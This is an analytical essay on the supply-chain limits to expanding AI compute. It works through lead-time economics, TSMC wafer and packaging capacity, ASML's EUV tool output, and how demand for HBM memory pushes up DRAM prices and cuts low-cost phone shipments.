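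Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money to build. American federal environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, so starting early can cut years from the wait after funding arrives. Preparing a site also costs little compared with equipping it. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts chips at 60–70% of a data centre's cost, and they are installed last. A developer can therefore secure land, permits and a power connection for more sites than it expects to use, and decide later which to equip. A chipmaker can't defer most of its spending in this way, because it must pay for the building and the machines before it sells any wafers.

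Edelman and Ho considered most of these replies and still expected a slowdown, though they admit there is little evidence on how much time extra spending can save.

### Ordering for a need that does not exist yet

Phasing and early permits help a company that knows how much it will want. Fast growth makes that hard to know. Suppose AI companies need N transformers this year and their need grows by a factor of G each year. In L years they will need N × G^L. If a transformer takes L years to arrive, they have to order that number today:

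today's order ÷ today's need = G^L

| Lead time | Need grows 1.1 times a year | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 years | 1.3 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 7.6 | 98 |

In an industry that grows 10% a year, a customer with a three-year wait has to order a third more than it needs now. Epoch AI estimates that annual additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the same customer has to order 15.6 times its present volume. If G is the annual growth factor and L is the lead time in years, the orders placed but not yet delivered equal (G^L − 1) ÷ ln G years of current deliveries. That is 1.6 years of deliveries for a one-year lead time and sixteen for a three-year lead time.

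Better chips reduce these numbers for everything except compute itself. If energy efficiency keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, power needs grow about 1.87-fold a year. A buyer of power equipment with a three-year lead time would then have to order 6.5 times what is needed today, which is still far outside a manufacturer's normal experience.

Lead times also add up along the supply chain. A supplier with a free production line may deliver in two years. If it first has to spend three years building another factory, the wait is five years and the multiple rises from 6.3 to 98. No customer places an order that large, and no supplier that went through the last slump would build for it without guarantees.

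Small forecasting errors grow large when lead times are long. Suppose companies order enough capacity to grow 2.5 times a year, but their need only doubles each year. With a one-year lead time, a fifth of what arrives is surplus, and with a three-year lead time, nearly half is. If their need triples each year instead, after three years they receive only 58% of what they need. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes a milder case in which hyperscalers plan for 30% growth a year over five years but turn out to need 40%. By 2030 they are 20 gigawatts short of the roughly 66 they need. Because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, they would have to notice the mistake by 2028 to fix it in time.

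### Time to build and adjustment costs

Economists have two standard ways of describing why firms cannot acquire capital instantly, and both apply here.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott introduced the idea of "time to build" to explain booms and recessions. In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Prescott and Kydland, 1982), new capital takes several periods to construct and produces nothing until it is finished. If a project takes J quarters and firms start projects of size s(t) in quarter t, the usable capital K follows

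K(t + J) = (1 − δ) × K(t + J − 1) + s(t)

where δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each quarter. The capital available over the next J − 1 quarters thus depends entirely on projects that firms have already started. A sudden rise in demand can push up prices in that period but cannot add any capacity.

Kydland and Prescott set J at four quarters and spread the cost evenly over them. That was probably too short even for ordinary projects. Lawrence Christiano and Richard Todd, in a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis paper, cite a survey of industrial projects that took an average of 22 months, including seven months of planning at the start. Millar (2005) found that investment across the American economy takes at least a year to respond to a change in technology, and that the new capacity can take up to two more years to become productive. A three-year wait is therefore not unusual.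 It causes so much trouble for AI because AI, unlike most industries, is trying to grow several-fold in that time.

The other approach treats speed as something a firm can buy, at a rising price. Robert Lucas used such "adjustment costs" in 1967, and Hayashi, in *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q* (1982), connected them to the value of the firm. They filled a gap in the theory of investment, which could determine how much capital a firm wants but not how fast it should acquire it. In a common version, a firm with capital K that adds an amount I in a year pays

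I + (φ ÷ 2) × I² ÷ K

where φ measures how costly it is to hurry. The squared term makes the cost convex, meaning that each further increase in speed costs more than the last. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *A Note on Aggregate Investment in Australia*, gives an example with φ = 10. A firm that adds about 2.6% to its capital pays 13% extra, so each dollar it spends buys 88.7 cents' worth of equipment. With this formula, doing the same job in half the time exactly doubles the extra cost. Groth (2015), in *Fixed Capital Investment and Tobin's Q*, expects it to more than double, because hurried firms make more mistakes and disrupt their own work.

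According to Hayashi's theory, a firm should keep investing until the cost of one more unit equals what that unit is worth. If q is the value of an additional unit of capital divided by its purchase price, the best rate of investment is

I ÷ K = (q − 1) ÷ φ

A firm doubles its capital in a year only if new capital is worth twice what it costs when φ = 1, or eleven times what it costs when φ = 10.

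For AI, the relevant K is that of its suppliers. To double AI's supply without taking from other customers, an industry has to expand by 5% if AI companies use 5% of its output, and by 60% if they use 60%. The extra cost per dollar of new capacity is proportional to I ÷ K, so it is twelve times as high at 60% as at 5%, whatever the value of φ.

AI companies do pay for speed. The data-centre developer QTS spent $55.1 million to bring one project forward by four months, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter that cites a regulatory filing. Such spending can easily be worth it. If chips account for 65% of a $35 billion site and lose their value over three years, each idle month wastes about $630 million. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes a similar case for paying more for power generation, which is only about 7% of a data centre's cost. Doubling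 its price would raise the total by 7%, a modest premium if the chips start working several months sooner.

Extra spending saves less time further up the supply chain. A developer can hire a second shift of electricians or outbid someone for a finished building, and Colossus shows how much time that can save. But unless the toolmaker expanded before the order, a chipmaker that doubles its budget still has to wait 12 to 18 months for its lithography machines and then spend months installing and tuning them.

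## What limits the number of AI processors that can be made?

In 2023, advanced packaging was the main limit. As TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging lines, data centres and their power supply became the bigger worry. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing and wafers had become the main limit. Patel expects that in 2028 or 2029 the main limit will be the EUV tools that print circuit patterns on the wafers.

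Packaging was the easiest of these to expand. The wiring between a processor and its memory is much coarser than the wiring inside the processor, so packaging lines don't need EUV tools, and other companies can do some of the work. Packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor have handled CoWoS orders, and Google and Amazon use EMIB, a rival technique from Intel, for some of their chips. Google and Amazon can get N3 wafers only from TSMC.

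TSMC's packaging lines would be full whether packaging or the supply of N3 wafers limited chip production. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its N3 wafers can fill. If it matches one to the other, both run full, and more packaging alone would produce no more chips. The energy consultancy Enverus still calls packaging the main near-term bottleneck, and TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in October 2026 that demand for CoWoS packaging remained strong, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

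Packaging capacity could become scarce again as packages get bigger, because fewer fit on each wafer. A lithography tool prints at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, an area called a reticle. According to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, the company already mass-produces packages five reticles in size and is developing versions of nine and fourteen. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most sixteen five-reticle packages or five fourteen-reticle ones.

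### Clean rooms before machines

TSMC can't add machines to its N3 fabs because it has run out of clean-room space. Chiam and colleagues expected in March that TSMC would fall short of demand for another two years. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's annual capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, and fabs take years to build. In the meantime, TSMC is moving some N3 process steps to other fabs that have room.

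Once a fab is running, each wafer still needs months of processing. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a 2021 industry figure of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. It also examines how much AI could speed this up. Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys reported that they could run some of the calculations behind chip masks 40 to 60 times faster. In the fab itself, AI raised equipment throughput by only 3–5%, and only in selected uses.

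TSMC is building faster than it ever has. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on 15 October 2026 that nearly 25 projects were under way. The company plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six more abroad over the next few years, 华尔街见闻 reports. It had already planned three new N3 fabs and has added a fourth, in Tainan, according to 聯合新聞網. The Tainan fab is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, which is quick for a project announced in late 2026.

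The same report projects that TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity will more than double in 2027. That will help AI less than it might seem, because phone chips are moving to the process and its output is still small. In the third quarter of 2026, 2-nanometre production brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 33% for N3, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on capital investment in 2026. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, $13.8 billion of it in the third quarter, according to Market Business News's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. It has to spend 40% more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach even the bottom of its range. TSMC has given no figure for 2027. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect $75 billion on average, and the highest forecast that 华尔街见闻 quotes, from UBS,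 is $90 billion. Those amounts would be 20–45% more than in 2026, but most of the additional spending will produce no wafers until 2028 or later.

In November 2025 Wei said that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its largest customers planned to use, according to *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). He did not say which processes he meant, and customers who expect a shortage may ask for more than they need. But he was still describing a shortage in June 2026, when he said at the shareholders' meeting that it would be "a long time" before TSMC could meet demand, according to *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years* (Cabili, 2026). In October the company said that demand for AI chips still far exceeded what it could supply.

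TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona and wanted at least 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in the United States. Wei said in June that this goal was becoming unattainable because environmental permits take too long and there are too few skilled construction workers. TSMC's second Arizona fab, however, is slightly ahead of schedule. The building is finished, the company is installing the machines, and production is now due to start in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC has also sent a team to look at sites in Texas.

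### One gigawatt in wafers, exposures and tools

Patel estimates how many AI chips TSMC and the memory makers could make if they had all the clean rooms they wanted. The estimate starts from one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips.

A fab prints a layer of a chip by coating the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shining light on it through a stencil called a mask. An N3 wafer goes through about 70 of these exposures, and about 20 of them need EUV light.

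| Wafers for one gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 on N3 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 6,000 on 5-nanometre processes | about 14 | 0.1 million |
| 170,000 of DRAM | about 5 | 0.8 million |
| | | 2 million |

Patel gives the wafer counts, the 20 exposures for N3 and the total. The 14 exposures for the 5-nanometre process come from Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math*, a website that puts the first version of N3 at about 25 EUV layers, 80% more than the 5-nanometre process. The DRAM row is the total minus the other rows. So about 40% of the EUV work in a gigawatt of AI chips goes into memory.

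Patel assumes that an EUV tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

Printing a gigawatt's worth of chips a year therefore takes 3.4 tools, which he rounds to 3.5. The tools last for many years, so the same 3.5 can print another gigawatt's worth every year.

Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools in March 2026. Patel expected ASML to ship 70 that year and 80 the next, rising to about 100 in 2030, for a total of roughly 700. If all of them were used to make AI processors, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year, at 3.5 tools per gigawatt. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that supply.

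Money does not limit the number of lithography tools ASML makes. The three and a half tools needed for a gigawatt of data centre cost about $1.2 billion, and the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the gigawatt would cost 2.4% more.

### How fast does an EUV tool work?

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour looks much too low compared with ASML's specifications. In April, ASML (2026) rated its current model at 230 wafers an hour, up from 220, and promised 260 for the next one. At 230 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would take only 1.1 tools, and 700 tools could supply more than 600 gigawatts a year.

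But a tool's rated speed applies under set conditions. Layers that need more light take longer, and tools in a fab also spend time waiting for wafers. TSMC's output gives a rough check. A 5-nanometre wafer needs 14 exposures and an N3 wafer needs 20, so the roughly 3.8 million wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC made on these processes in 2025 needed about 62 million. That would have taken 35 tools at the rated speed, or about 105 at Patel's. The world had about 250 tools and TSMC is by far the largest maker of advanced processors, so Patel's figure is much more plausible. An ASML rule of thumb also supports it. According to Live in the Future, ASML said in 2018 that one tool could print a single layer on 45,000 wafers a month, or 540,000 a year.

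The rule predates the current models, so the true average may now be somewhat higher. At 100 wafers an hour, a gigawatt takes 2.5 tools, and 700 tools allow about 275 gigawatts a year.

ASML expects its tools to get faster too, reaching 330 wafers an hour in 2031, 43% more than today, with a 1,000-watt light source. Patel left such gains out to keep the example simple, so his figure of 200 gigawatts is a little low.

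### Where the tenfold comes from

A tenfold increase from the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 would mean adding 200 a year. There could be enough EUV tools for that by 2030, but only if none were used for phones, PCs, ordinary servers or ordinary memory. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts occupy 70 of the 250 to 300 tools, or about a quarter. The number of tools grows about 2.5-fold by 2030, so the other factor of four would have to come from using all of them for AI.

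This seems to conflict with Patel's claim, in the same interview, that AI can't take any more chip capacity from phones and PCs. The two are easier to reconcile if he meant N3, where AI's share is already just under 60%. AI's share across all EUV tools is much lower, because many of them are used for other processes and for DRAM. Those tools could in principle do more AI work, but a DRAM line can't switch to making processors, and moving a tool to another fab means taking it apart and reinstalling it.

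The estimate of 70 tools is rough. Patel's wafer counts are for Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping only in the second half of 2026. Most Nvidia chips installed this year are still Blackwells, whose 5-nanometre wafers need fewer EUV exposures. The 20 gigawatts also exclude the rest of the world. But Enverus independently estimates that AI used 20–25% of all EUV exposures in 2025, so a quarter is probably about right.

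Enverus forecasts 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, within a range of 18 to 35, compared with Patel's 200. It expects AI's share of exposures to rise only to about 30%, with most growth coming from new tools. Applying that share to Patel's figure reduces it to 60 gigawatts, which explains most of the gap. Another factor of about two could be explained if Enverus counts only the power of the chips while Patel counts the whole site. In that case, the two forecasts nearly agree on the tools' total capacity and differ mainly on AI's share of it.

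Gigawatts also understate growth in computing power. If computing power per watt keeps improving at the 1.34-fold a year that Pilz and colleagues found, and a gigawatt still takes the same number of wafers, each gigawatt in 2030 will deliver 3.2 times as much computing power as in 2026. With 700 tools at Patel's speed:

| AI's share of EUV exposures in 2030 | Gigawatts added that year | Power added, compared with 2026 | Computing power added, compared with 2026 |
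|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 30% | 60 | 3 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 100 | 5 times | 16 times |
| 100% | 200 | 10 times | 32 times |

AI needs only a slightly larger share than it has today for the computing power added each year to grow tenfold by 2030. If these annual additions grow steadily to that level, total installed computing power will pass ten times its end-of-2026 level around mid-2030, about a year later than on the current trend.

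This depends heavily on how quickly chips become more efficient. If computing power per watt improves by a factor of only 1.2 a year, additions to AI computing capacity would grow fivefold if AI chips took 25% of all EUV exposures and sixfold if they took 30%. A tenfold increase by 2030 would take nearly half of all exposures.

Fab capacity would also have to grow with the supply of machines. Making 200 gigawatts of AI processors a year would take 11 million N3 wafers, almost three times TSMC's combined output of 5- and 3-nanometre wafers in 2025. That is over 900,000 a month, and Patel says no company makes a million wafers a month on a single process. Making 60 gigawatts a year would take 3.3 million wafers, which seems feasible under TSMC's current building plans, though the company has not published its wafer capacity for 2030.

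### Why ASML can't simply double its output

Patel divides an EUV tool into four main parts, each with its own slow supply chain.

- The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. It drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses flatten the bead into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light.
- Zeiss makes the mirrors. Each tool has about 18, built up from many extremely thin layers, and a defect in one layer or a slight error in the curve can ruin a mirror. At 65 tools a year, that comes to about 1,200 mirrors, so the work is closer to a craft than to mass production.
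- Another stage, made in Connecticut, carries the mask. It accelerates at about nine times the force of gravity.
- The stage that carries the wafer moves in the opposite direction just as hard. Successive layers have to line up to within about three nanometres, so each moving part has to be accurate to less than one.

ASML assembles and tests the tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and reassembles it, which takes many months. Patel thinks fewer than a thousand highly specialised people work on the optics at Zeiss, and new staff need long training. He also says neither company had tried very hard to expand. In March they were planning for about 100 tools a year, while he thought the AI companies' plans would require a couple of hundred.

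ASML has since raised its plans twice. In April it expected to ship at least 60 standard EUV tools in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. By July it planned to ship about 65 in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Customers had already ordered nearly all of the 2027 output. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says in the company's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that even this won't meet demand and that ASML is looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028.

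Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) converts the percentages to about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, up from 44 in 2025. Patel had thought ASML would barely pass 100 by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. Seven months later, ASML was aiming for that level two years sooner.

Targets can be missed. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* records an earlier plan for capacity to make 90 EUV tools a year by 2025, but ASML shipped about half that many that year, possibly because customers ordered fewer. This time, customers are placing orders for 2028 and asking about 2029 and 2030.

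Faster production raises the total number of tools slowly, because chipmakers add each year's tools to those they already have. If ASML's output reaches 110 tools a year in 2028 and stays there, chipmakers will have about 755 at the end of 2030. If output keeps growing 30% a year, they will have about 860, enough to make 245 gigawatts of AI processors a year instead of Patel's 200.

### A hundredfold

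A hundredfold increase from 20 gigawatts a year is 2,000 gigawatts a year. Making that many Rubin chips would take 7,000 tools, and at 100 new tools a year, ASML would need more than 60 years to build them. Over so long a period, most of the increase in computing power would come from better chips, so nobody will build 2,000 gigawatts a year of Rubin chips.

If AI keeps a quarter of all EUV exposures, ASML's output keeps growing 30% a year and computing power per watt keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, annual additions of computing power will reach 100 times the 2026 level around 2035. If AI triples its share, they will reach that level about two years earlier. If ASML's output instead levels off at 110 tools a year and AI's share stays constant, the date slips only to about 2036, because most of the increase still comes from better chips. If chips also improve only 1.2-fold a year, it slips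 to about 2041.

All of these dates are later than the end of 2031, when the installed stock would have grown a hundredfold on the current trend. They do not account for limits on memory makers' clean rooms, electricity or funding, so they are closer to the earliest dates that EUV tools allow than to forecasts.

### More from the tools that exist

Chipmakers have already begun to increase the output of their existing EUV tools by upgrading them, which is the quickest way to raise capacity because it needs no new clean room. ASML sells these upgrades, many of them software that takes little machine time to install, and it expects revenue from servicing and upgrading installed tools to grow by about 50% in 2026. But the gains per tool are modest. ASML's next model, due in 2027, is rated 13% faster than the current one, and the company will ship only small numbers that year.

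High-NA EUV tools, which are newer and print finer patterns, could save more. According to ASML, chipmakers report that one High-NA exposure can replace three ordinary EUV exposures and cut the process steps from about 100 to 10. Intel already uses the tools in production, and Samsung plans to use them for DRAM in 2028. TSMC is waiting until around 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough.

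Engineers could also run more power through each chip. A gigawatt spread over 55,000 N3 wafers is about 18 kilowatts per wafer. If chips drew twice as much, half as many wafers would fill a gigawatt, and Patel's 700 tools could make 400 gigawatts' worth of chips a year. But computing capacity would rise much less. Raising a chip's clock speed usually requires raising its voltage too. In the simplest model, power then grows with the cube of the speed, so doubling the power makes the chip only 26% faster. A company that is short of wafers but has electricity to spare might accept that, though the chips would be harder to cool.

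### Older fabs

Fabs can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV tools by printing each layer in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML will ship about 130 of the more advanced immersion DUV machines this year and plans to ship 30% more in 2027. Patel's interviewer argued that new chips made on older lines might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second and its later B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion, but part of that threefold gain comes from better design, which new 7-nanometre chips could also use.

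Patel replied that raw speed is misleading, because a large model runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread its model over 160 chips. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. An older process fits less computing power on each chip, so more data has to travel over the slower connections. Blackwell chips perform about 20 times better than the older Hopper generation (which includes the H100) when both run DeepSeek's model at 100 tokens, or word fragments, a second. That difference is far larger than Blackwell's advantage in raw speed.

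But TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on the same generation of manufacturing process. The factor of 20 came from design and networking, so it also shows how much engineers can gain without smaller transistors. Patel accepts that some of these improvements would carry over to a new 7-nanometre chip. Huawei, for example, has put two processors in one package to make up for its older process. He thinks AI companies may turn to old fabs if they become desperate enough. Chips from those fabs would need more power for the same calculation, and each would still need scarce memory.

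### New fabs and new toolmakers

Besides TSMC, only Intel and Samsung have leading-edge fabs open to outside customers. Samsung will share production of Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips with TSMC and has begun to supply chips for Nvidia's data-centre products, according to Chiam and colleagues. The American government supports Intel. Both companies are behind TSMC technically. They could relieve the shortage of clean rooms, which is the tighter limit now, but they buy their EUV tools from ASML, as TSMC does. If ASML is the limit by 2029, moving an order from TSMC to Samsung will not increase the total number of chips made worldwide.

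The same goes for Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk plans in Texas. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, an online analysis, puts Terafab's target at one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) and its earliest volume production at around 2031, based on Musk's estimate of five years from groundbreaking. If that target is annual, Terafab would need about 3,500 EUV tools at Patel's rate, more than ten times as many as exist. TSMC is discussing whether it could use the plant's capacity, but insists on running any shared fab itself. Such a deal would give TSMC more clean rooms, which may be Terafab's most useful contribution this decade.

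Only a second maker of EUV tools would remove the dependence on ASML, and China is the only country trying to create one. American and Dutch export rules bar its chipmakers from buying EUV tools, and so far all its 7- and 14-nanometre production runs on ASML's DUV machines. Patel is confident that China will make DUV machines entirely on its own by 2030, perhaps 100 a year. He also expects it to have working EUV tools by then, but not many. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make it reliable enough for mass production. At that pace, Chinese EUV tools would start to add to the world's supply in the second half of the 2030s.

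## Why did memory become scarce, and who goes without it?

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips requires about three times as many DRAM wafers as N3 wafers. Until recently most of the world's DRAM went into phones, PCs and ordinary servers. AI orders now take up about half of memory makers' capacity, and the resulting shortage affects phone buyers.

### Why AI chips need HBM

To produce each word fragment, an AI chip has to read the parts of the model it is using from memory. It also has to read the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far, which grows as the text gets longer. Ordinary memory would deliver this data so much more slowly than the processor can use it that the processor would spend most of its time waiting.

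Data enters and leaves a chip along its edges, and the reticle limits how long those can be. Designers often give two sides to memory and the other two to links with other chips. Patel compares what two kinds of memory can deliver along the same 13 millimetres of edge:

HBM4: 2,048 bits × 10 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes a second

DDR5 (ordinary DRAM): 128 bits × 8 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 ≈ 0.13 terabytes a second

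The DDR5 figure would be half as much with a 64-bit connection, so HBM is 20 to 40 times faster. If a model has to read 25 gigabytes at each step, one HBM4 stack can supply data for 100 steps a second, and DDR5 for only about five. A chip can serve many users in one step and read the model once for all of them, but it has to read each user's KV cache separately.

HBM gets its speed from a stack of DRAM chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. Those connections take up space on every chip, and one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of working, only 78% of twelve-layer stacks would work. Patel's interviewer says that HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Patel uses four. So making 100 gigabytes of HBM uses wafer area that could have produced 300–400 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 25 to 33 phones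 with 12 gigabytes each.

This ratio is getting worse. Samsung expects the chips in the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, to be larger and need many more layers of metal wiring, according to *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026).

### From losses to shortage

Memory makers lost money in 2023, when prices were very low. According to Patel, they built no new fabs for three or four years and did not make strong profits again until 2025.

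In the meantime, AI developers released reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. These steps enlarge the KV cache, so each user needs more memory. Patel says SemiAnalysis was already predicting in 2024 that memory demand would surge. Prices took about a year to reflect this, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building. Because a fab takes two years to build, he expected little new space for machines until late 2027 or 2028. For now, DRAM makers are shorter of buildings than of EUV tools.

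Some capacity can arrive sooner. Micron bought an older fab from a Taiwanese chipmaker, and the two Korean companies are fitting more production into their existing plants. SK Hynix (2026) plans to have its M15X fab at full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of its new Yongin site in full operation in 2027.

Samsung raised its chip investment by 62% in 2026, to 76.8 trillion won, and plans another sharp increase in 2027. It doubts that the 2027 increase will add much to output even in 2028, because building a fab and starting production take time. The company can easily afford to build. According to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026), its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter alone, more than the division will invest all year.

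New fabs will also add fewer bits than earlier ones did. SK Hynix told investors that HBM uses more production resources and that finer manufacturing processes no longer raise output as much as before (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

### Prices and order books

Large buyers usually negotiate contract prices for DRAM every quarter. The research firm TrendForce has published these estimates and forecasts for 2026 and 2027:

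| Quarter | Change in DRAM contract price from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | about +80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about +40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) |
| First quarter of 2027 | +5–10% (forecast) |
| Second quarter of 2027 | +3–8% (forecast) |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 | +0–5% each (forecast) |

The second- and third-quarter figures come from IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), which puts the fourth-quarter increase higher, at about 20%. The forecasts come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). By these figures, contract prices nearly tripled between the first and fourth quarters of 2026 and are forecast to rise another 8–31% by the end of 2027.

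Average prices have risen more slowly than new contract prices. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a high-twenties percentage in the third quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). One likely reason is that long-term contracts now limit price increases on nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026).

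Much of the memory output for the next few years already has a buyer. SK Hynix has long-term contracts with 14 large customers, typically for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes amounts still under negotiation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, and customers keep asking for more. Samsung has also signed long-term memory contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten others.

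SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, while Samsung says only that the market will stay tight through 2028. Both benefit if customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early, so their forecasts deserve some caution. But the research firm IDC also now expects a longer shortage than it did before. In February 2026, its analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027, but by December IDC expected no relief before the second half of 2028. Counterpoint, another research firm, still expects prices to level off around the middle of 2027. Even then, they would settle at several times their old level.

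AI companies pay these prices too. In March Patel put memory at about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending for 2026. By August TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) put it at 47% of the big cloud companies' spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expects their total spending to rise 50% in 2027. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. It would be hard to add much more computing capacity while spending 9% less on processors, buildings and power equipment, so either their budgets will grow by more than 50% or memory's share will be smaller than 68%. Either way, a good part of the growth in spending covers higher memory prices and adds no computing capacity.

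### Cheap phones go first

An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM. In March Patel estimated that the price had risen from $3–4 a gigabyte to about $12, which raised the cost of that memory from roughly $50 to $150. Apple can absorb part of that or add it to the price of a $1,000 phone. For a $100 phone with 4 gigabytes, the same increase would add more than $30, about a third of the phone's price. Makers of cheap phones also have thinner margins and fewer long-term memory contracts.

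Patel expected phone sales to fall to 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027, but his 2026 figure was far too pessimistic. IDC (2026) counted 1.26 billion phones shipped in 2025 and now expects a 14% fall to 1.09 billion in 2026. Phone makers shipped 290 million in the first quarter and 255 million in the third. To end the year at 800 million, they would have had to ship only 255 million in the other two quarters combined. SemiAnalysis' own written forecast of a drop of just over 10% was much closer.

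The 2027 forecasts are also milder than his. IDC expects a further fall of 12.6%, to 953 million phones, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Counterpoint expects a fall of only 6%, followed by a partial recovery in 2028, according to ETV Bharat's *Smartphones Sales To Fall Again In 2027* (2026). But the decline steepened during 2026, from 4% in the first quarter to 22% in the third.

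Patel was right about which phones would disappear. IDC estimates that shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to 285 million in 2026 and about 180 million in 2027. Shipments of phones above $200 will rise slightly between 2025 and 2027, from about 737 million to 773 million, partly because some phones that used to cost less than $200 now cost more. The average price of a phone will rise to $682 in 2027, and total phone revenue will grow a little even though phone makers will sell 25% fewer phones than in 2025.

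Shipments have fallen much less at the larger phone brands than at the smaller ones. In the third quarter Apple shipped 4% fewer phones than a year earlier and Samsung 6% fewer, while Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo each shipped 29–35% fewer, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). Samsung also makes memory, and its chip division earned a record profit, but its mobile and networks businesses still lost 0.6 trillion won in the quarter because of higher costs, according to Mathur's *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (2026).

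IDC expects PC shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 11% in 2027, to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. Makers of televisions, set-top boxes and wearable devices are even less able to pay more for flash storage, the other main type of memory chip. The large memory makers are still cutting production of the DRAM used in these products, and buyers now depend heavily on smaller Taiwanese suppliers, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026).

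Flash prices rose 63% in the second quarter and DRAM prices 47%, according to IDC. Patel had expected falling phone sales to hold down flash prices more than DRAM prices, because a larger share of flash goes into phones and PCs. But AI companies also needed a lot of storage. TrendForce expects demand for data-centre drives, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026.

### How much more can AI take?

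When Patel spoke in March, consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand. In December IDC estimated that AI orders and long-term supply contracts took up about half of DRAM and flash capacity. AI's share may be a little lower, because carmakers and phone makers have also begun to sign long-term contracts. If AI's share is half, diverting memory from other uses could at most double its supply.

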